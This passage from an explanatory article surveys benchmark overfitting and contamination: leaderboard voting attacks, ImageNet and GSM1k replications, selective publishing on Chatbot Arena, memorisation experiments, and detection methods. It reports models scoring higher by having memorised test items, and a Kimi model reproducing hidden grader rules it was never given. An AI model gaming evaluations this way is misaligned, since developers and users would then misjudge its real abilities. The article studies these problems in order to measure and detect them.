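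Submission caps are cruder but easy to enforce. By the formula for the vote, an attacker would score about 54% on 1,000 items with 20 submissions and about 60% with 100. Rounding scores helps only if the steps are roughly 1/√n or larger, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items. When Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, it rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Kaggle also bases its final rankings on hidden answers that it doesn't use for the public leaderboard, which protects the prizes even if the public scores are inflated. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends that organisers decide contests only on items for which they never reported a score.

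### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most research benchmarks had no such protection. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were both heavily used for about a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same source collection as the old ones. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the original instructions. They then ran existing systems on the old and new images.

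| Benchmark | System | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

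Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, where the drop equalled about five years of progress. Sampling error could explain only a point or two. The order of the systems hardly changed, however. In Recht and colleagues' main table, which lists systems spread across both rankings, the rank correlation between old and new scores is 1 for the seven CIFAR-10 systems and 0.98 for the eight ImageNet systems, where only the top two changed places. Systems this far apart in accuracy are less likely to change places than close rivals, so these correlations overstate how stable the order is near the top.

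To find out whether overfitting caused the drops, Recht and colleagues split the change for each system into three parts:

old error − new error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning on the old test images. The distribution gap is the effect of the new images being slightly different, for example harder. Comparing many systems' scores can help separate the two effects, which is impossible with one system's two scores. Later systems came after more years of tuning, so if tuning had produced their gains, those gains should shrink on new images. Recht and colleagues found that the gains grew instead, with each additional point on the old test corresponding to 1.69 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test.

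Those slopes are less impressive than they look, because slightly harder images lower the accuracy of a system at 98% much less than that of one at 86%. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty, each system has a skill, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If the new images are harder by a constant amount, every system drops by the same distance on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy), and the slope on that scale is 1. On that scale, a line through the best and worst systems in their main table has a slope of about 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for ImageNet. So there is no sign that later systems lost much of their lead, and little sign that they coped unusually well with new images.

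Small choices in selecting images can move scores that far. For each photograph, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only how they used these shares.

| New test set | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
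| Matched to the old images' shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them, so harder images are a plausible but unproven cause of the drop. Workers selected the old images 71% of the time on average, almost the same as for the matched set, on which accuracy fell most. The workers' selections therefore don't capture whatever makes the matched images harder for the systems. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning could have raised every system's old score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the rankings looking just as stable.

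Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers normally split one set of hidden answers into a public and a final part, so both come from the same collection effort. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in over a hundred contests and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle limits submissions. Unlike researchers tuning on a public test set, participants also know that the final ranking uses other items, which gives them a reason not to overfit to the public ones. In a further replication in 2019, Yadav and Bottou released a new test set of recovered digits for MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits. Mania and colleagues report that the pair observed no overfitting on it.

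### Why the rankings survived

Real systems resemble one another much more than random lists do. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet systems and found that, on average, two systems were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If systems of the same accuracy had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. Mania and colleagues saw similarly high agreement among the many CIFAR-10 systems that an automated search for good designs tries out.

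Similarity between systems weakens the voting attack, which depends on combining many lists with unrelated errors. A majority vote among near copies produces only another near copy. Similarity also reduces the number of effectively different systems that the union bound has to cover. For 50,000 images and a margin of 1 point, the ordinary bound allows for about 257,000 systems fixed in advance, and the version that accounts for similarity allows for about four times as many. This improvement is modest because even a large change in k, the number of systems, barely changes the margin. Mania and colleagues get much larger improvements only by adding an assumption about how the systems' errors overlap.

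Similarity between systems also makes rankings more reliable. Two systems' scores on the same test differ only because of the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If they score 65% and 67% on 1,000 items and their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points. If they are both right or both wrong on 85% of the items, it is 1.2 points. An unusually easy test set would raise both scores but leave the difference much the same, so the comparison can be more reliable than either score.

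Researchers' habits may have limited overfitting to shared test sets, as the Ladder is designed to do. People usually adopt a new system only when it clearly beats the previous best, so they ignore many of the small differences that the attack exploits. Blum and Hardt suggested this in 2015, and Recht and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for their results, though their data did not favour it over other explanations. Hardt returns to the idea in his 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He gives the field's norms and practices more credit than its statistical methods, and treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

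Hardt's strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in nearly everything except size. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he reports that when the researchers trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their ImageNet ranking was therefore not a result of fitting its particular test images. But the researchers trained every design on the same data, and companies do not do that with competing language models.

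### Submitting only the best of several versions

Commercial leaderboards also give companies a reason to test many versions and publish one. On Chatbot Arena, people read two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. There is no answer key to memorise. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale gives chatbot A this probability of beating chatbot B:

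P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chatbot Arena scores models by users' votes, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes between two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that, under an undisclosed policy, the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of their preferred one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Picking the best result violates the scoring method's assumption of unbiased sampling. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions on the real site and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

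Identical models' scores differ only by chance. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of ten identical models would score about 10 points too high on average. New votes after publication would gradually remove this advantage. For versions with that many votes, most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like them, which new votes would not remove. A company allowed to try ten versions on the site's voters can find out what they prefer, which a competitor allowed only one version has to guess.

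## When test items enter a language model's training data

A benchmark's answers may also appear in a language model's training data, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the web. When researchers add test items to training data on purpose, the effect on the score ranges from nothing to more than 50 percentage points. The effect depends mainly on the size of the model, the number of copies, any later training and the length of the answer.

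Test items can enter the training data at any stage. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge, loosely filtered body of text. In *post-training*, developers fine-tune the model on example answers and often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good attempts. Cheng and colleagues also include leakage after release, when people's conversations with a model expose test items to its developer.

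### How the items get there

Test items enter training data most directly through a web page or code repository that contains the benchmark. *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) lists some less obvious routes, without measuring them: notebooks that reproduce a paper's results, forum threads arguing over a tricky question, and company reports that print sample questions with their answers.

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check it for test items. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched 1% of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data for their paper *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo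 team, which had filtered its data and was reporting ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error.

Paraphrases are harder to catch than exact copies because most filters look for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words, or a broader task that includes it. They found at least one for 75.9% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When they tested the filters that several AI companies have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

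The MBPP figure may include matches that were not copied from the benchmark. One of the matched problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise in programming courses. Most such exercises will appear in any large collection of ordinary code, even if nobody copied the benchmark, and learning to solve them is a large part of learning to program.

Translated test items also get past filters that match words. Cheng and colleagues describe research in which models trained on translated test sets scored higher on the English originals. The effect depends on how well the model handles the other language, and it almost disappears for languages with little training text.

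Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and a model that has memorised a benchmark could pass on its questions and answers this way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was given five solved examples and one test question from MMLU. The model answered the question and then wrote out the next three in the test set, with their options and correct answers. A developer who used such a model to write practice questions could end up with test items without knowing it.

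### Exposure to the answer alone

A training page may contain a question, its answer, or both. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of the answer alone. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a unique key and four possible values. Nothing in the task shows which value is correct, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess and will score 25%.

Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, with 64 training examples per answer. Each task therefore has scores from a version trained on its answer and a version that was not, which removes the problem that memorised items may be easier than others. Exposure raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 3.2 points on database tasks and 7.2 points on Python tasks. Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 points on database tasks and 4.3 points on Python tasks.

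These gains are modest for 64 repetitions, but their size depends on Singh's settings, which included scaling down the fine-tuned changes to the models. The experiment shows that the answer alone is enough to raise a score, but it does not give a typical gain for commercial models.

### Adding test items during pretraining

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how much contamination matters. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had very little effect on the results. Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that it may have raised scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. Such estimates cannot show whether a model did better on contaminated items because it had memorised them or because they were easier. An experiment can show this if researchers choose at random which items go into the training data.

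In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added benchmark questions to the training data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of training, and inserted the others 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random positions. (Their description of the method has 36 instead of 32.) They also removed near-duplicates, because one question in a benchmark often gives away the answer to another.

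The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022 as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

| Parameters | Questions not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
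| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of each test question in the training data raises the 350-million-parameter model's score to 55.7%, higher than the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score on questions absent from its training data. Inserting 10,000 questions once into the data for the 774-million-parameter model adds only about half a million tokens to 15.5 billion, or 0.003%. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy result that a single copy could add as much as 3 points.

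Larger models memorise more from the same data. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each test item added 5 points to the score of a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points to that of a model with 1.6 billion. Training on more data reduces this effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but gave no detectable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

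### What later training erases

Most recent models train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests (more than ten times as much for Llama 3 70B), so it matters whether the extra training removes what a model has memorised. Bordt and colleagues tested this by putting all the copies of test items into one early stretch of training and then continuing with new text. Every level of repetition still raised the score after one more Chinchilla's worth of tokens, but after five, even 144 copies made no detectable difference.

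The same study then tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by resuming its training from a partly trained version. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PiQA.

Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a routine step that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each update multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ. The direct contribution of an old example after N further updates is therefore about

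e^(−γλN)

of its original size. With typical values of γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 updates. In the experiments, memorised answers faded faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. That is a cautious estimate, but it gives no assurance about anything Llama 3 met in the other 90%.

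Forgetting also requires new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage levelled off above zero. Copies spread evenly through training raised scores more than copies bunched at the beginning or the end. Cheng and colleagues similarly report that evenly spread contamination had the most lasting effect in machine translation. Copies that a developer collects from the web and shuffles into a training set are probably closer to evenly spread than to a single early block, so the result for early copies may understate how long the effect of contamination lasts.

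*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated much of the design on a newer OLMo-2-type model. The effects of contamination again grew with repetition and faded with further training, but the model still had a statistically significant advantage on questions repeated 144 times after five more Chinchillas of training.

### Long answers are harder to recite

In a multiple-choice test scored the way Bordt and colleagues scored theirs, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. A competition mathematics problem may need hundreds of tokens of working. If a model reciting a solution gets each next token right with probability q, it gets all T tokens right with probability q^T. At q = 0.99, the probability of reciting the whole solution correctly is 86% for 15 tokens and 2% for 400.

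*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest version of the MATH experiments mentioned earlier. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and their training data contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly any more problems than without contamination. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought accuracy back to almost zero, so the models had learned only to recite the solutions. Singh's gains survived rewording, but the key that identified each answer stayed the same, and his models had only a short value to recall.

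The q^T calculation is too pessimistic for heavily repeated text, because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe the average difficulty of token t, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, as

E + A·t^(−α)

The probability that the model recites the whole solution perfectly is e to the power of minus the sum of the difficulties over the solution. If E is well above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum stays finite, and the model can recite even a very long solution.

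At higher sampling temperatures, a randomly chosen wrong token is more likely to stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. In small models that could not otherwise solve the problems, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 2 at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination. A stronger model might be less affected, because it could depart from a memorised solution and still work out the answer, or could have memorised only the final number.

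Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models whose training data contained fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but worsened them for models with more, because the heavily contaminated models forgot some of what they had memorised. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of earlier contamination.

### Why leakage can be strong or negligible

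In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the conflicting results in terms of a model's capacity and its incentive to memorise. Capacity is the number of parameters, and incentive is how much memorising the test items reduces the model's overall prediction error in training. They measure the dose of contamination as the share of all training tokens that come from the benchmark.

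This accounts for much of the disagreement. A hundred copies of MATH come to 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the training data for the 344-million-parameter model but only 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 70B. Adding new text lowers the dose, which fits the finding that longer training weakens the effect of contamination. But Llama 3 70B also has 200 times as many parameters, and none of these experiments involved training a model of nearly that size from scratch, so the results do not establish how much a given dose adds to the scores of today's largest models.

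The share of training data that test items take up doesn't alone explain the effect of answer length. In Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model, four copies of each question made up at most 0.03% of the training data and raised the score on those questions by 11 points. Ten copies of MATH made up about 0.2% of the data for a model of nearly the same size and raised its score by almost nothing.

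How large the effect looks also depends on how it is measured. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fitted curves to their models' error in predicting the test solutions and estimated the lowest error that a model could reach with unlimited computing power without training on the test. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy of the test had a lower error than this limit, although one copy barely changed the number of problems solved. The limit is extrapolated from small models, but the comparison shows that a model can retain clear traces of a test without scoring higher on it.

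Post-training carries a higher risk than these pretraining results suggest. Its datasets are much smaller, so a few copies of a test item make up a larger share of the data, and little or no training on new text follows that could make the model forget them. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data are an example.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of contamination using MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten versions of half of MuSR's items, with four versions of each item. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those items than models fine-tuned on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR, which they had not trained on.

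Spiesberger and colleagues describe four duplicates per 10,000 examples as a natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating half of a benchmark at once also contaminated 5% of the data. The gain on the untouched half is harder to dismiss. It means that contamination can raise scores on items that are not in the training data, so comparing clean and contaminated items within a benchmark may underestimate the effect of contamination.

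### New questions for an old mathematics test

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can still test it on new items that match the old ones, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. The best-known example for language models is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write its 1,205 problems without using language models. The problems resemble those in GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems.

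The new problems were matched to the old ones by number of solution steps and size of answer. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. The new set therefore seems no harder, so a drop in a model's score is unlikely to come from difficulty.

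In tests between April and July 2024, the worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. These models are now far out of date, so the figures are evidence about how contamination works, not about current systems.

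Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops (p = 0.03), which suggests that some models had partly memorised the questions. There were exceptions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K examples in their published training data but hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about the correct reasoning without the questions themselves. They also mention adaptive overfitting and training on similar problems as possible causes.

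Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems even if it was trained on the old ones. In the formula for memorised items, p_g is then close to p_m, so memorisation adds little to the score. Contamination should therefore matter most on tests that are hard for the model.

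### Practising for the test without its questions

A model can also improve on a benchmark by training on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to add question-and-answer material to pretraining. They fitted this equation:

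accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the newer ones lost their advantage. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places in the ranking on average, and by up to 21. Rankings that stay the same on new test items, as they did for ImageNet, can therefore still depend on how much practice each model has had.

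The newer models had become better at the lettered multiple-choice format, and memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation for their lead on MMLU. The lead disappeared when the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to each answer's text, without listing the options. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice.

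Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as malpractice. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. The researchers likewise propose training every model on the same practice material before comparing them, though this requires computing power, and suitable material may not exist for every task.

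Whether this training is fair depends on what the developer claims about the results. A developer who teaches a model to answer multiple-choice questions breaks no rule and gives it a real, if narrow, skill, but it would be wrong to present the resulting rise in MMLU score as a gain in knowledge. Practice is also hard to distinguish from contamination, since the models that trained on half of MuSR improved almost as much on the other half.

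### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest comparisons mostly test Chinese models, whose developers publish the parameters. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. This is weaker evidence than GSM1k because the changes may have made the tasks harder, and the paper reports no check of this with people or with models that could not have been trained on the originals.

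Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to reproduce test rules it was not given. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets tasks for AI agents working at a command line and grades them with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model produced requirements that appear in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. Some of these could be good guesses. For example, when asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, and harmony textbooks give similar ranges. But when Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who first reported the behaviour, edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the Kimi K3.1 they tested still applied the old rule.

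The clearest cases come from *base models*, which have had pretraining but not post-training. The researchers let four base models keep writing after answering a test question. They counted another item as leaked only if the model reproduced its whole question, any options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring spacing and capitals. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions. The last two columns give average scores over 20 benchmarks, before and after marking every leaked item wrong.

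| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Score with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2% | 68.6% |

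ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked items are marked wrong, but it may not be the weakest of the four, because this marking assumes that it could have solved none of those items unaided. It would still rank first if it could have solved more than about 69% of the leaked items it got right, and last if it could have solved less than about 39%. The first outcome is plausible, since the two models with little leakage average 78% and 80% over all the benchmarks. On HumanEval, ERNIE's accuracy without memory could be anywhere from 3.7% to 100%, so its score there is no longer useful for judging the model.

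## Detecting whether a model has seen the answers

Few models reproduce test items as readily as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, so researchers usually have to look for subtler signs of contamination. The methods they can use depend on whether the developer releases the training data, the probabilities the model gives to each token, or only the model's answers.

| Method | Access needed | Result | Main weakness |
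|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram search | Training data | Passages that share wording with an item | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Embedding search | Training data | Passages with a similar meaning | Also finds similar tasks that nobody copied |
| Membership test | Token probabilities | A score for each text | Confuses the style or date of a text with exposure to it |
| Order test | Token probabilities | A p-value for the whole benchmark | Needs several copies in the published order |
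| CoDeC | Token probabilities | A percentage for the whole benchmark | Cannot separate test items from similar training items |
| Completion or recall probe | Answers | Recited text | Misses items the model remembers but does not recite |
| Altered items | Answers | A gap between two scores | The gap can have other causes |

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test items. The usual method breaks each item into *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and looks for them in the training text. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models for robots, describes a search that uses 5-grams, gives rare ones more weight, and compares the question and the answer with each passage it finds.

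An n-gram search can miss paraphrases because they may not share a single n-gram with the original. The questions "where are the cones in the eye located" and "where are cone cells located in the eye" have the same answer, but the longest run of words they share is "in the eye". A 5-gram search finds no match, while a 3-gram search would also match every other sentence that contains "in the eye".

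An *embedding* search can catch such pairs. It uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then retrieves the training texts closest to each test item. IronLLM's developers ran this search on their fine-tuning data. They counted a match as contamination only if it had the same meaning as the test item and asked for the same thing, and they excluded similar examples written independently. It is hard to tell whether an example was written independently when the task is a standard exercise, such as flattening a nested list.

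Even a search for exact text can miss copies when the data are too large to scan directly. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched the Stack v2, a 68-terabyte public collection of code, through a 90-gigabyte index. The index ignores spaces and records a 50-character sequence starting at every 50th character of each file. A snippet shorter than 99 characters may not contain a whole recorded sequence, so the researchers padded short snippets with the surrounding code. The index returns a false match about 0.1% of the time.

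One study searched the training data for the faulty and corrected versions of one-line Java bugs, and found neither version for 67% of the pairs. Having the corrected line in the training data made the tested models only slightly more likely to write it, while having the faulty line made them more likely to repeat the bug. A match in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a score is too high.

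### Membership tests and the problem of dates

Some developers let outsiders see token probabilities but not the training data. A *membership test* uses these probabilities to score how likely it is that the model trained on a given text. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, since training on a text makes its tokens more probable. But simple, repetitive text can also score high, because it is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it.

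*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a common refinement called Min-K%, which averages over only the least likely K% of tokens. With K = 20, the score of a ten-token sentence depends only on its two least likely tokens. An unseen sentence usually contains a word or two that the model would not predict, such as a rare name, but training on the sentence makes even those words more probable.

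Researchers often measure these tests by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this partly to training, because a model trained on a huge collection only once or twice retains little of any one text. Seen and unseen texts also overlap in wording, which makes them harder to tell apart.

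*CheckMIABench* (2026) confirms this with a cleaner comparison. It takes a model partway through its first pass over the training data and compares texts the model has already trained on with texts from the same collection that it has not yet reached, so the two groups differ only in that respect. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no test had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

Earlier studies had reported much better results, mainly because their seen and unseen texts came from different periods. One widely used collection, WikiMIA, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a program to separate the two groups by their words alone, without using a language model.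 When allowed to flag 5% of the unseen texts by mistake, the program identified 94.7% of the seen ones. The best published membership test identified 43.2%, less than the 52.3% identified by a simple rule based on the latest date mentioned in each text.

Das and colleagues beat the best reported results on all eight collections they examined, though only narrowly on some. Matching the dates more closely does not fully solve the problem. Scientific articles from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as articles from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a computer-vision conference. Differences in topic cause the same problem, so comparing an old benchmark with a newer one on other subjects may reveal little about exposure.

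Because the signal from each item is weak, *dataset inference* pools it over many items. It combines several membership scores and tests whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model than a reference set it has not seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that it gave the right result in 28 of 32 cases when both sets came from the same source. On OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training data, it was right in 12 of 18 cases, fewer than the 15 that always answering "not seen" would have got right. It wrongly flagged the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as seen in all three versions of the model, perhaps because they differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used as the reference set.

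### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no separate set of unseen texts. It compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's items in their published order with the probability it assigns to the same items in shuffled orders. If the published order is random, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which item follows which.

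The tester joins the items into one long text, records the log-probability the model gives to it, and repeats this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (m + 1)

Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −200, where numbers closer to zero mean more likely. Nine shuffles give −203, −205, −199, −204, −206, −202, −207, −203 and −205. Only the −199 shuffle is more likely than the published order, so p = (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2, which is no evidence of contamination. If that shuffle had been −201, p would be 0.1, the lowest value nine shuffles can give. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

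Oren and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. They divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks and shuffle the items within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The published order only needs a higher log-probability than the average shuffle, and the p-value can become extremely small.

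To find out how many times a benchmark must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. Outside MMLU, the only clearly low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions. Among about 30 tests, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance roughly 3% of the time, and they warn against reading much into it.

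The test gives false alarms if the published order is not random. A model might assign a higher probability to questions sorted by topic even if it has never seen them, and Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files have this kind of order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination by several multilingual benchmarks, including PAWS-X and XQUAD. Those findings also depend on the original order being random.

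### Adding an example from the same benchmark

CoDeC, the method Zawalski and colleagues propose, measures whether seeing one item from a benchmark helps a model predict another. It has three steps:

1. Record the average log-probability the model gives to an item's tokens.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat for the other items and report the percentage whose log-probability fell.

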